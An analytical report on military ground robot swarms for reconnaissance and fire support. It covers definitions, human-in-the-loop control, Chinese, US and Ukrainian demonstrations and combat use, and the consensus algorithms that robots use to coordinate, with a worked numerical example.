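# Ground robot swarms for reconnaissance and fire support: how they coordinate and learn, and who controls them

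## What is a ground robot swarm, and what is it meant to do?

A ground robot swarm is a group of land robots that adjust to one another by exchanging information with nearby members, without a person steering each one. The robots are uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), which have wheels, tracks or legs and carry nobody aboard. Armies are interested in using swarms for many jobs, including guarding perimeters, clearing explosives, and search and rescue. Reconnaissance and fire support raise most of the questions about control. Reconnaissance means finding out what is in a place, and fire support means firing weapons to help other troops or robots.

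*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes what any robot does, alone or in a group, as a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Cameras, satellite positioning and, on larger machines, laser rangefinders collect data. Chips and software turn the data into a plan, and motors and whatever other equipment the robot carries execute it. An onboard computer, a computer elsewhere or a soldier holding a controller a kilometre away can make the decisions, and much of the confusion about swarms comes from not asking which of them does.

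### Where the idea came from

The military idea of swarming predates robot swarms. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000) sorted the history of fighting into four forms: the melee, in which everyone fights alone; massing, in which people fight in ranks; manoeuvre, in which separate formations move against a weak point; and swarming, in which small, scattered units strike from all directions and can do so repeatedly. Swarming depends completely on fast and robust communication, which is why, in their account, it had appeared only occasionally, as with Mongol horsemen or in the Battle of Britain, and why they expected the information revolution to make it a regular doctrine. Their swarm consisted mostly of people, in platoon-like "pods" that joined into company-like "clusters", and they counted uncrewed aircraft among several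 tools already available. They also warned that a swarm fighting at close quarters might come close to an uncontrolled melee, and noted that the US Army's experiments with a fully digitised force had at times given commanders more information than they could handle.

*Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm* (Scharre, 2014), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the idea to robots instead of soldiers. Scharre claimed that cooperating autonomous robots could bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield. He expected much of the technology to be widely available, so the advantage would go to whichever militaries first worked out how to use it. In a follow-up article, *Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), he argued that robots suit swarming better than people do because it requires a constant flow of information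 between many small units and obliges a commander to treat each unit as more or less expendable. He conceded in the same article that military concepts for swarming were "largely unexplored", and both his case and the RAND study's rest far more on history, analogy and early demonstrations than on field trials.

### Three things the press calls a swarm

Arquilla and Ronfeldt's RAND study uses "swarming" to mean a way of attacking, while the robotics literature uses it to mean a way of coordinating, so robots that map a mine together are a swarm even though they attack nobody. There is no agreed definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli offer a working one, robots that "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". News reports use the word more loosely, for at least three arrangements.

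**Many teleoperated robots.** Teleoperation means that a person drives or aims one robot through a live link. In the 1930s the Soviet Union built the Teletank, a small tank with a machine gun that a crew steered by radio from another tank. Twenty such vehicles advancing together may look like a swarm but, as Scharre puts it, "a deluge is not a swarm". Each vehicle needs its own operator and has no driver if its link fails. Teleoperation also needs many staff. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping one Predator aircraft in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. Pre-scripted displays can also look like swarms, with fewer staff. At the 2018 Winter Olympics Intel flew 1,218 drones at once, and an external computer commanded every one of them.

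Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report a comparison between a small team of robots that shares tasks and a basketball side, in which each player knows the plan, their own role and roughly what the others will do. For example, three robots might search a building. One takes the ground floor, another takes the stairs, and the third stays at the door to relay radio messages. Each drives itself, and they swap reports, but somebody or something assigned the roles beforehand. If the relay robot breaks down, the search continues only if the plan names a substitute.

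In a **swarm that coordinates locally**, each robot runs its own copy of the same rules and reacts to its neighbours and surroundings, rather than filling a role from a list. In a search, the rules might be to head for ground that no neighbour has covered and to stay within radio reach of two other robots. If three robots drop out, the rest spread into the gap without being ordered to. People still set the task. Scharre counts this as the main difference from ants and bees, because evolution shaped their behaviour, whereas people design a robot swarm and send it to do a particular task.

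Experts disagree about what counts as a swarm. Some of the specialists whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed want to distinguish teams from swarms, while others find the distinction useless. Some experts accept a swarm of two, and others want at least 40. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, give the strictest definition. They require a shared picture of the situation that survives the loss of any single member, and they exclude a hundred drones under one operator and any group that follows a leader machine. After interviewing at least a hundred specialists, they said they had seen no evidence of a true drone swarm anywhere. Bates runs a start-up that licenses software for this kind of system, so she has a commercial interest in a strict definition. Even so, checking whether the other machines carry on after the leader or central computer is removed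 is a good test.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, by contrast, list leader-and-follower as an ordinary way to coordinate a swarm, so the same demonstration can count as a swarm under one definition but not the other. An observer also can't identify a swarm from video alone, because a scripted fleet, a team and a swarm can all make the same movements. The observer needs to know what software is running and where.

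### From detection to assessment

Reconnaissance produces information, such as a map, a position, or a report that a bridge is intact. Several robots can cover more ground than one, look at the same object from different sides, and continue the mission if one of them is lost. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe extending sensor coverage as one of the most anticipated near-term applications of swarms.

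Fire support ends in an engagement, the use of a weapon against a particular target. Robots can carry the weapon, or they can find and report a target that a crewed gun several kilometres away then fires at. Because an unarmed scout can be part of an engagement, following the steps from first detection to result is more useful than classing unarmed swarms as harmless and armed ones as dangerous.

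| Step | Question | If a person does it | If software does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | A soldier watches the video | The program flags a warm or moving shape |
| Identify | What is it? | A soldier compares the image with other reports | The program assigns a label and a confidence score |
| Decide | Should anyone use force against it? | A commander weighs orders, law and who else is nearby | The program applies criteria that people wrote earlier |
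| Fire | Who or what releases the weapon? | A person releases it | The system releases it with no further human act |
| Assess | What happened? | An analyst studies new images | The program compares images from before and after |

An army can grant autonomy separately at each step, so a swarm has no single level of autonomy. A semi-autonomous robot performs some steps alone, typically moving and detecting, and leaves others, such as firing, to a person. A single step can also be divided. In one arrangement that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, a human operator chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to engage, and the robots then decide among themselves which of them will act. Several people can also share the human role. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, suggests that one controller could monitor the health of the vehicles, another could set goals, and another could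 approve high-risk actions such as the use of force.

The steps also depend on one another. If something is labelled wrongly at the identification step, whoever makes the decision relies on that wrong label. People also make many decisions before any robot moves, when they formulate the mission, gather intelligence, choose the weapons and set the conditions for their use. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli stress this because debates about autonomous weapons tend to focus on the last moment before an attack. They have a point, but a judgement made at headquarters in the morning cannot take account of someone who enters a target building at noon.

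### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Suppose six small, unarmed UGVs are searching a disused factory at the edge of a town. One detects a truck under a tarpaulin, and its software labels the truck as a military vehicle. The next step is to mark the truck as hostile on a map that every unit in the area can see.

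With a human in the loop, the label stays provisional until an operator has looked at the picture and approved the entry. This review adds delay, and nothing goes on the map if the operator is busy or the link is down.

With a human on the loop, the entry goes onto the map after, say, thirty seconds unless the operator cancels it. This is faster than waiting for approval, but an operator who is busy with another robot during that time lets the entry through without seeing it.

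With the human out of the loop, the software makes the entry at once and people learn of it from the map. Suppose the truck belongs to a family sheltering in the factory. An operator in the loop may notice this, if the picture is good enough and the operator looks properly. An operator on the loop has only thirty seconds to notice it. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can catch the mistake until it has reached the other units.

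For weapons, "in the loop" means a person must approve each engagement, "on the loop" means a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" means no person does either. These terms apply to a step in the chain rather than to a whole machine. The six robots could steer around rubble with nobody watching, label objects under supervision, and still need approval before they enter a building where people may be living. The arrangement can also change. On-the-loop supervision needs a working link, and somebody has to decide in advance whether the robots will stop or carry on unsupervised if the link fails.

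Diplomats often use the broader phrase "meaningful human control" for the standard that people must keep real influence over the use of force. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no shared understanding of what the phrase means, and the legal definition of an autonomous weapon is also disputed.

### Why land is harder than air

A UGV has to deal with walls, fences, rubble, ditches and mud, while a small aircraft meets few obstacles once it is clear of trees and buildings. A camera mounted a metre above the ground may show a ditch only when the robot is nearly in it, and a laser rangefinder can register tall grass as a solid barrier even though the vehicle could drive through it. UGVs also can't pass each other at different heights as aircraft can, so two that meet in an alley may block each other.

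One advantage of ground robots is that they may have the energy to travel further, according to an article from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) about an Army research programme. The programme's researchers simulated a mixed team in an area with a muddy half and a windy half. Ground robots used more energy in mud, and aerial robots used more in wind. A planning method that weighed energy against information sent the ground robots to the windy side and kept the aerial robots over the mud. This is a sensible division of labour, but the simulation treated bad ground only as a drain on energy. Real ground can also trap a robot, as deep sand on Mars trapped NASA's rover Spirit in 2009.

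Radio is the next difficulty, and it may be the worst one for a swarm, which by definition relies on nearby robots exchanging information. Antennas on UGVs sit close to the ground, where hills, buildings and foliage weaken or block the signal. Two robots on opposite sides of a concrete building can be thirty metres apart and out of contact, and a group split this way may end up with two different maps. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that wireless methods that work well in a laboratory may not suit military operations, where an opponent can jam, fake or hack the messages. Robots can also coordinate without messages by watching their neighbours, as fish do, but a wall that stops a radio signal usually blocks the view too. An aircraft overhead can relay messages between ground robots. The US defence research agency DARPA planned its OFFSET programme around mixed groups of air and ground robots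 in cities, though mixed swarms are reportedly harder to build than swarms of identical machines.

A UGV shares streets and doorways with civilians and its own side's soldiers, and it can hurt them simply by driving into them. People are often close and partly hidden when it sees them, and there is little time to tell a resident from a fighter. Friendly troops also move from their planned positions. Losing radio contact makes this worse, because a robot cut off behind a building cannot receive a warning that a friendly squad has just moved into the house next door.

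## What have armies shown so far, in exercises and in war?

Armies have shown groups of ground robots at air shows, tested them on training ranges and, in Ukraine, used them in battle. The reports are hard to compare because each tends to focus on whatever looked impressive. For each case, it helps to ask how many robots took part, who moved them, who chose the targets, who approved fire, and whether one robot learned anything from another.

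The evidence also varies widely in quality. State television can film a scene repeatedly and broadcast only the best take. An army press release usually includes a date, a place and a named official, which makes it easier to check, but the army still decides which results to leave out. Independent reporters are better placed to notice an operator holding a controller, if the army gives them access. Combat is the hardest test because an enemy is trying to make the robots fail, but most combat figures are one side's claims.

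### China's robot wolves

At the 2024 air show in Zhuhai, three "robot wolves", four-legged machines that can carry weapons, performed together as a lead wolf, a shooter and a support robot. 吴, 郭 and colleagues (2026) recalled this debut in a report for Chinese state radio, *中国机器狼又进化了！“狼窝”内部画面公开*, but did not report who steered the robots, or who would have picked targets or approved fire. The division into roles is consistent with anything from three hidden drivers to three robots coordinating by themselves, so the performance shows little more than that the machines exist and can move.

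The first public footage of China's robot wolves in a mock street battle came out in March 2026. The fullest description is 人民網日本語版's *初公開！中国のロボットウルフ群による市街戦映像* (2026), a report from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online based on coverage by the state broadcaster CCTV. A company called the China Ordnance Automation Research Institute developed this generation of robots. They reach 15 kilometres an hour and can climb a 30-centimetre ledge carrying 25 kilograms. The names of the three versions translate roughly as Shadow (the scout), Bloody (the attacker) and Polar (the supply carrier).

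The footage shows at least four robots. Two Shadows reach the target area, map it together and send the map to a command terminal with three screens. Meanwhile, a Polar catches up with a Bloody at a forward position. The Bloody approaches a mock target, aims its laser emitter and locks on, and smoke rises from the target to signal a hit.

The shared map is the most interesting part, because two machines can merge what they see only if their estimates of each other's positions are consistent. But the map went to a terminal, and according to 人民網日本語版, a command post can use that terminal to direct several wolves and the drones above them. This looks more like a team under a headquarters than a swarm whose members react to one another, though it's impossible to tell from the film who drove the robots in each shot. The hit is even weaker evidence, because a laser has no recoil and its beam does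 not drop, the target was a dummy, and the report mentions no bystanders or decoys that the robot had to distinguish from it.

人民網日本語版 reports that in real combat the robots normally identify and aim at targets by themselves, and a human gives the final confirmation before they fire. This describes how the robots are supposed to work. The film doesn't show an operator rejecting a doubtful target, which would be better evidence that the confirmation matters.

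Dagens, a news site that cites CCTV and the South China Morning Post, reported a much larger claim about the same robots. It said researchers describe a collective "brain" with which the wolves communicate, adapt and make decisions as a unit, without constant human direction. Nothing in the footage, as described, requires a collective brain. Two scouts can build a joint map with ordinary mapping software, and one robot can aim at a dummy without help from the others. The developers could make a much stronger case by filming what happens when the command terminal is switched off halfway through or a scout is removed without warning. One developer described "coordination without communication", in which machines anticipate each other's moves without an active signal, as a long-term aim. The programme also featured 96 aerial drones that adjust their positions in formation, but they are a different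 system in a much easier environment, and their success would not carry over to robots on rubble.

The robot wolves appeared again in December 2026, as a "wolf den". 吴 and colleagues visited the hall three days before that year's air show opened. Ben Chi, an expert from the state arms maker China North Industries Group, told them that the robots had now formed a pack. He described what a single robot carries: cameras at the front, laser sensors all round, and a weapon module that accepts an automatic rifle, rockets or even a small missile. He did not say how many robots make up the pack, how they divide the work or what happens if one fails, so his account does not show that the robots could work as a group.

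### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

DARPA has run exercises with larger mixed groups under its OFFSET programme, but its clearest recent demonstration of scouting that leads to fire involved only four ground vehicles. They searched for targets together at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, in front of about two dozen military and government visitors. Okdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* relays Eric Pilgrim's account, published on the US Army's website a week later. The vehicles belong to DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), which develops software meant to drive over rough country at least as fast as a human driver.

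The test began with a simulated threat warning based on satellite images, which an operator used to give the vehicles their mission. The lead vehicle drove up a track looking for targets while the other three waited behind. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target and stopped for orders. Two of the others moved up the track to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target on a hill about 275 metres away. The last vehicle came forward as the leader crossed the crest. Three of the four vehicles carried an aerial drone that could observe or attack.

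The system is semi-autonomous, with software doing most of the driving and a human in the loop for firing. To set a route, an operator only had to mark a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then used their own sensors to assess the ground. The software also searched for, detected and tracked possible targets, and sent each detection as a cropped picture to a person, who decided how to respond. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that the robots do not fire until a human tells them to, and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* likewise reports that an operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

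It is less clear how far the vehicles coordinated with one another. In a blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware, DARPA wrote that they "worked as a team", and the sequence on the hill does look like teamwork. But it is unclear from the published accounts whether two vehicles moved up because they detected that the leader had stopped, because they were following a plan, or because an operator sent them. If an operator sent them, Fort Knox was a test of four good self-driving vehicles under one command post, rather than of coordination between them. None of the accounts mentions the robots learning from one another either. Gregory said the driving software had taken about five years to develop, and engineers can now load it onto any vehicle with the right sensors and electronic controls. So the four vehicles may well have had the same skills without learning them from one another.

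The accounts also differ on whether the box was the target. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, a Romanian report based on a Business Insider interview with Gregory, describes the target as a closed box with a drone inside. Okdiario, drawing on the Army's account, says the lead vehicle carried the box and the drone inside was part of the vehicle's equipment. The Army's version is more likely, because its photo captions identify the drones as single-use attack craft from Anduril, mounted on vehicles from Overland AI, and another of its photos shows a mock enemy vehicle damaged in the demonstration. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on any secondhand account for the finer details.

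The Army called this the first complete test of the system, from a satellite image down to the ground. Earlier tests covered separate parts at the companies' own sites. The request came from US European Command, which wanted to send robots out beyond its own front line, and Fort Knox stood in for European terrain. Okdiario notes that the Army published no figures for hits, misses or response times. One successful simulated shot before invited guests provides almost no evidence of how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, or how long an operator takes to decide. DARPA planned another test for December to collect soldiers' opinions, and Gregory called soldiers the best evaluators because they are honest. If DARPA also publishes their complaints, that test could produce more useful evidence than the October one.

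Soldiers had used RACER vehicles before. In November 2025, Inside GNSS reports, troops of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment took some to the National Training Center in California, where the regiment plays the enemy in large mock battles. The vehicles carried surveillance equipment and did long-range reconnaissance, a job normally done by crewed scout teams, with less reliance on satellite positioning and without a detailed map made in advance. For scouting, an exercise against a live opponent is a harder test than Fort Knox because the other side moves, hides and does not cooperate. The report does not include how many vehicles took part or what they found. A month earlier, engineers at Fort Hood had used a heavier RACER vehicle to help open a lane through a minefield. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) presents this as part of the legacy of the programme, which is nearing its end.

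### FireAnt and the launch at Grafenwoehr

The US Army has tried the FireAnt, a small four-wheeled robot made by Swarmbotics AI, in two settings. In August 2026, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones Is A Sign* on a Bradley, a tracked armoured infantry vehicle, carrying FireAnts. Small robots have little range, and an armoured carrier could bring them close to where a unit needs scouts. Trevithick describes scouting and attacking with robots from such a carrier as possible future uses.

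The second trial took place at Tan-Tan in Morocco from 3 to 14 October, during a counter-drone exercise. According to Indian Defense News' *FireAnt Robot Lays Ground Sensor Network To Spot Incoming Enemy Drones* (2026), Army photographs show a FireAnt with six sensors on angled rails along its sides. The robot drops them one at a time, each lands upright on short legs, and together they form a network that detects approaching drones. The Army hasn't disclosed whether the sensors work by sound or by sight, what their range is, or how well they performed.

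The robot was doing reconnaissance and carried no weapon, so nobody had to approve fire. The exercise was for semi-autonomous systems, and the organisers required them to keep working under electronic interference. FireAnts can reportedly operate in semi-autonomous groups, but the photographs show one robot laying a group of sensors. The sensors may well exchange data with one another, which could be useful to soldiers, but they can't move once they are on the ground. The Army hasn't announced a purchase or a date for putting the sensor-laying version into service.

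A month later the US Army held a live-fire demonstration at Grafenwoehr in Germany. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes it as part of an evaluation of options for future formations. On 12 November a cargo drone dropped smoke near a practice target, and a ground robot called R3NEGADE then launched 18 small attack drones from a rack on its back. A second R3NEGADE carried a Javelin anti-tank missile on a remotely controlled mount. *Drones kamikaze* (TV Azteca, 2026) reports that soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade made a separate strike with a drone that a pilot steered through its camera. Troy Brannon, an adviser to the Army command that ran the event, said the command wanted cheap options that combine commercial technology with existing weapons.

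The Army says the 18 drones attacked autonomously. That could mean that they flew to coordinates a soldier had typed in, or that they found the target themselves and divided it up among themselves. 24 Канал's *Американський наземний робот запустив рій із 18 дронів-камікадзе*, a Ukrainian report, notes that the Army did not disclose how the operator and the software divided the work or how the drones coordinated. TV Azteca reports that no soldier was operating them from alongside, but one could still have been operating them from a screen further away. It is therefore unknown who chose the target and who approved the attack. There is also no report of learning.

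The swarm at Grafenwoehr was aerial. A ground robot launched it, and nobody reported the two R3NEGADEs coordinating with each other. The exercise still matters for fire support on land, because one driverless vehicle that releases 18 aircraft has the reach of many vehicles, and a single approval could set off 18 attacks. But it did not test whether ground robots can coordinate despite mud, walls and broken radio links.

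### Ground robots in Ukraine

Nearly all the combat evidence comes from Ukraine. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region, with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft flown through an onboard camera. The ground robots watched the enemy, cleared mines and fired machine guns. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general who has written about ground robots since 2018, counts the attack among the more significant examples of drone combat in the war. He also points out that the vehicles needed human operators. They were therefore controlled more like the Soviet Teletanks than like a swarm. He doesn't give the exact number of robots used or how many were lost.

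Ground robots have since become routine in Ukraine, mostly as carriers. KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* (2026) reports more than 9,000 missions in March 2026, up from fewer than 3,000 five months earlier, and 24,500 in the first quarter. By then 167 units had fully integrated robots into their work. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August alone, exceeding the total for the first quarter. These are Ukrainian figures, and units have a reason to log every trip because, according to KATC, they earn credits for successful missions and spend them on more robots. Even so, changes in logging alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

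The most ambitious use came in Operation Vivaldi, a 2026 offensive around Lyman in the Donetsk region. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reports that the Third Army Corps, which led the offensive, claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements over four phases. Reuters could not independently verify Ukrainian accounts of the fighting, although open-source analysts had recorded changes in who held the ground. Christopher Tuck of King's College London called the result a local success rather than a decisive change in the war.

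In the operation, robots scouted for soldiers and for other robots, carried supplies, evacuated wounded, laid and cleared mines, and attacked with explosives, machine guns and grenade launchers. Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander in the 125th Separate Heavy Mechanized Brigade, estimated that they handled about 80% of the corps' frontline logistics. London Business News' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines* reports the corps' claim that robots carried out more than 15,700 missions and moved about 3,300 tonnes of supplies. The corps also claimed more than 3,000 Russian casualties over the first two phases, but that figure covers the whole force, not just the robots, and nobody outside the corps has verified it.

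Some of the more specific claims concern mine clearance. Censor.NET, a Ukrainian news site, reported in *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles* that one team with ground robots cleared 30 kilometres of routes in two nights without casualties among the engineers. By the corps' own estimate, two companies of engineers would have needed a week. The site also reported that robots were removing about 60% of the anti-personnel mines in the corps' area. It is plausible that robots speed up clearance, because a team that can accept losing a robot to a mine can work much faster than one on foot.

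The corps also says it was the first in history to drop ground robots from heavy bomber drones, a claim RBC-Ukraine reported on 25 September in *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines*. Some robots landed more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian front, and Ukrainian operators thought the confusion they caused mattered most. In November, Kupriianov described the method as one large drone dropping one small robot. No account of the drops describes the robots working together after landing.

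It is hard to say how much of the ground was won because of the robots, because the corps did much else to help the offensive. Ryan reports that it reorganised its command beforehand, struck fuel pipelines and depots far behind the front, and set up radio beacons to keep its aircraft flying through jamming. He reads the corps' own videos as showing robots working within an ordinary combined force, without replacing it. Vivaldi is good evidence that an army can use ground robots on a large scale in an offensive, but it can't show what would have happened without them.

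#### Who was steering

None of these mission totals separates robots that a person steered from robots that steered themselves, so the share that was teleoperated is unknown. The descriptions suggest that most were. In September 2026, Reuters reporters visited NC13, the Third Army Corps' ground-robot unit, whose machines took part in Vivaldi. The Straits Times' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, which carries their report, describes operators using handheld controllers and black-and-white video from the battlefield to fire a robot's machine gun into a line of trees. The operators coordinated the robots by talking to one another over Discord, a chat service.

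This is the best single piece of evidence on who controls armed robots in Ukraine, because outside reporters watched it happen. It is only one visit to one unit, and the army chose what the reporters saw, but an army that wanted to impress visitors would be unlikely to hide autonomous robots and show them people using game controllers instead. The deputy commander, whose call sign is Bar, told the reporters that factories don't make enough ground robots to send them in swarms, as armies do with aerial drones. He also said that the robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as infantry can. He used "swarm" to mean a large number of robots. Making more hand-steered robots would not be enough to send them in such numbers, because they would also need more operators.

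Reuters also reported, according to EconoTimes, that Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, was used to direct many of the operation's strike drones and other uncrewed systems. That fits with remote control over long distances. It also means some of the machines depended on a link to a distant network, whereas a swarm in the strict sense depends on links between neighbours.

Some Ukrainian robots drive themselves. In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (November 2026) reported that one robot had covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. It followed a three-dimensional map that soldiers had made by scanning the route with a laser. The crew still kept watch, but they could look out for mines and Russian drones instead of watching the road. This removes the most tedious part of the operator's job and is probably very useful on a supply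 run that a unit repeats every night. It works only where someone has been able to scan the route first, and shelling can change a road overnight. The RACER vehicles in California had a harder driving task because they had no detailed map, but they were not under attack.

#### What happened to the robots

Reported losses are heavy. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a commander in the Khartia formation says that robots that once survived 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near Kupiansk, because of FPV drones and mines. If robots all over Ukraine had lasted only that long, August's 25,000 missions would have used up roughly 6,000 to 8,000 machines, compared with about 2,000 at the earlier rate. The commander describes only one sector, which may be much worse than average, so the real figure could lie anywhere in that range or below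 it.

Other units publish what their robots achieved but not how many they lost. Artan, a special unit of Ukrainian military intelligence that joined one phase of Vivaldi, reported that its robots travelled 4,258 kilometres, rescued 45 soldiers and delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies during the summer of 2026. *The machines taking the bullets* (London Business News, 2026) points out that the unit did not disclose how many vehicles it used or how many trips they made, so the totals do not show how well the robots survive.

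*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported on 6 November that Russian drones had defeated the attack outright. "Zero soldiers" means that no soldiers advanced with the robots, though crews may have steered each one from a shelter. Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed. Scharre made this argument from expendability in general terms a decade earlier, and it may be right, but it depends on how much Russia spends to stop each robot. If a cheap aerial drone can reliably destroy a more expensive ground robot, sending more robots makes the exchange worse for Ukraine, unless the robots draw fire away from soldiers or use up drones that Russia can't replace.

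Ukraine's leaders still plan to use far more ground robots. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, commander of the Third Army Corps, wants robots to replace around a third of the corps's frontline troops by the end of 2026, and President Zelenskyy ordered the supply of 50,000 ground robots in April.

### The cases side by side

No army in these cases has publicly shown ground robots learning from one another, in the sense that one robot's experience changes how another behaves afterwards. The two Chinese scouts shared a map, which gives a robot information about one place but doesn't change how it drives or searches in the next. In Ukraine, the only learning between units that anyone has described is by human crews, who try something, drop what fails, and pass the rest on to other crews and to manufacturers.

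In the table, "unclear" means that the published accounts do not settle the point. The table includes the November supply robot, which drove solo, for comparison.

| Case | Ground robots | Who moved them | Who chose targets | Who approved fire | Learning between robots | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai air show, 2024 | 3 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None shown | State media |
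| Chinese urban footage, March 2026 | At least 4 | Unclear; a command terminal can direct them | Unclear; the robot aimed at a mock target | A human, according to state media | None shown; two scouts shared a map | State television |
| "Wolf den", December 2026 | Unclear | No movement reported before the show | None | None | None shown | State radio |
| Fort Knox, October 2026 | 4 | Software, inside a corridor that an operator marked | Software proposed, an operator decided | An operator | None shown | Army press release, through news reports |
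| FireAnt in Morocco, October 2026 | 1 in the photographs | Semi-autonomous; details unclear | None; it laid sensors | No weapon reported | None shown | Army photographs and trade press |
| Grafenwoehr, November 2026 | 2, one of which launched 18 aerial drones | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None shown | Army press release, through news reports |
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Dozens | Human operators | Probably operators | Probably operators | None reported | Combat record, secondhand |
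| Operation Vivaldi, 2026 | Total unclear | Mostly operators, as far as described | Operators, in the unit that Reuters visited | Operators, in the unit that Reuters visited | None reported | Combat record: army claims and one independent visit |
| Attack with 28 robots, reported November 2026 | 28 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | Combat record, press report |
| Supply robot on a scanned route, November 2026 | 1 | Software, with a crew watching | None | None | None reported | Press report |

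## How do the robots coordinate without a central controller?

Robots without a central controller have to agree among themselves on what is around them, divide the work and stay in radio contact. Accounts of army demonstrations rarely explain which methods the robots use, but researchers have published detailed descriptions of many such methods. The US Army Research Laboratory and several universities work on these problems in a programme called DCIST. *Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST) Collaborative Research Alliance* (Piekarski, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) summarises the programme's work from October 2018 to September 2020, which covered how robots sense and plan together, how to control groups of different kinds of robots, and how to keep a group working after losses or jamming.

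### Agreeing on a shared picture

Consensus is a procedure by which robots reach a common estimate by repeatedly averaging with their neighbours. Each robot starts with its own measurement. In every round it sends its current estimate to the robots in radio reach and then moves some of the way towards theirs. *Exploiting the Superposition Property of Wireless Communication For Average Consensus Problems* (2018) gives the standard rule, in slightly different notation:

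x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + ε Σ_j a_ij (x_j(k) − x_i(k))

- i is the robot that is updating its estimate, and j stands for each of the other robots in turn.
- k counts the rounds, so x_i(k) is robot i's estimate after k rounds and x_i(k+1) is its estimate one round later.
- a_ij is the weight of the link from j to i. In the simplest case it is 1 if robot i receives robot j's messages and 0 if it doesn't.
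- Σ_j means "add up over all the other robots".
- ε (epsilon) is the step size, which sets how far a robot moves towards its neighbours in one round.

Suppose four UGVs stand in a line and each can exchange messages only with the robots next to it. All four have measured the width of the same flooded road, and their poor sensors gave estimates of 2, 4, 6 and 12 metres. In each round, every robot adds up the differences between its neighbours' estimates and its own, then moves its estimate by a quarter of that sum (ε = 0.25). Robot 1 is 2 below its neighbour, so it rises by 0.5 to 2.5. Robot 2 has one neighbour 2 below it and another 2 above it, so it stays at 4. Robot 3 has differences of −2 and +6, which add up to 4, so it rises by 1 to 7. Robot 4 is 6 above its neighbour, so it drops by 1.5 to 10.5. The four estimates still add up to 24, as they will after every round, so the only number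 all four can settle on is the average, 6.

| Round | Line intact | Middle link cut at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 6, 12 | 2, 4, 6, 12 |
| 1 | 2.5, 4, 7, 10.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 7.5, 10.5 |
| 5 | 3.9, 5.1, 6.8, 8.1 | 3.0, 3.0, 8.9, 9.1 |
| 25 | 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 | 3.0, 3.0, 9.0, 9.0 |

If the middle link fails at the start, one pair settles on 3 and the other on 9. This failure is dangerous because the robots in each pair agree with each other, and the rule gives them no way to detect that the other pair has a different answer. The separated pairs also reach agreement sooner than the intact line does, so quick agreement between neighbours is poor evidence that the whole group agrees. An operator connected to only one pair would see no sign of trouble.

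If the link returns, the same rule brings all four robots to 6, because their estimates still add up to 24. *Bridge Consensus* (2015) gives the general condition for networks that change. The robots don't all have to be connected at any one moment, as long as the links that occur over some stretch of time would together connect them all, and this keeps happening.

Another weakness is the time it takes to reach agreement. According to *The fastest linearly converging discrete-time average consensus using buffered information* (2022), the speed depends on how well connected the network is, and robots that stop early are left with an error. After five rounds in the line, robot 1 still holds 3.9 and robot 4 holds 8.1, instead of 6. If all four could hear one another, the same rule with the same ε would put every robot on 6 after one round. Increasing the step size, ε, doesn't solve the problem.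 *AI-Driven Consensus* (2025) gives a safe range for ε between zero and one divided by the largest number of neighbours any robot has, so the upper limit in this line is 0.5. With ε = 1 the robots overshoot, and after two rounds they hold 4, 10, 0 and 10.

The same work shows that the result is the plain average only if the link weights balance. If robot 4's receiver breaks but its transmitter still works, its estimate stays at 12 and the other three robots' estimates slowly rise to 12. Even a perfect network gives only the average of the measurements, which one bad sensor can pull far from the true value. The basic rule uses each measurement only once, at the start, so if the water rises while the robots are still averaging, they will agree on an outdated width. *Tutorial on dynamic average consensus* (2018) covers versions designed to track changing measurements.

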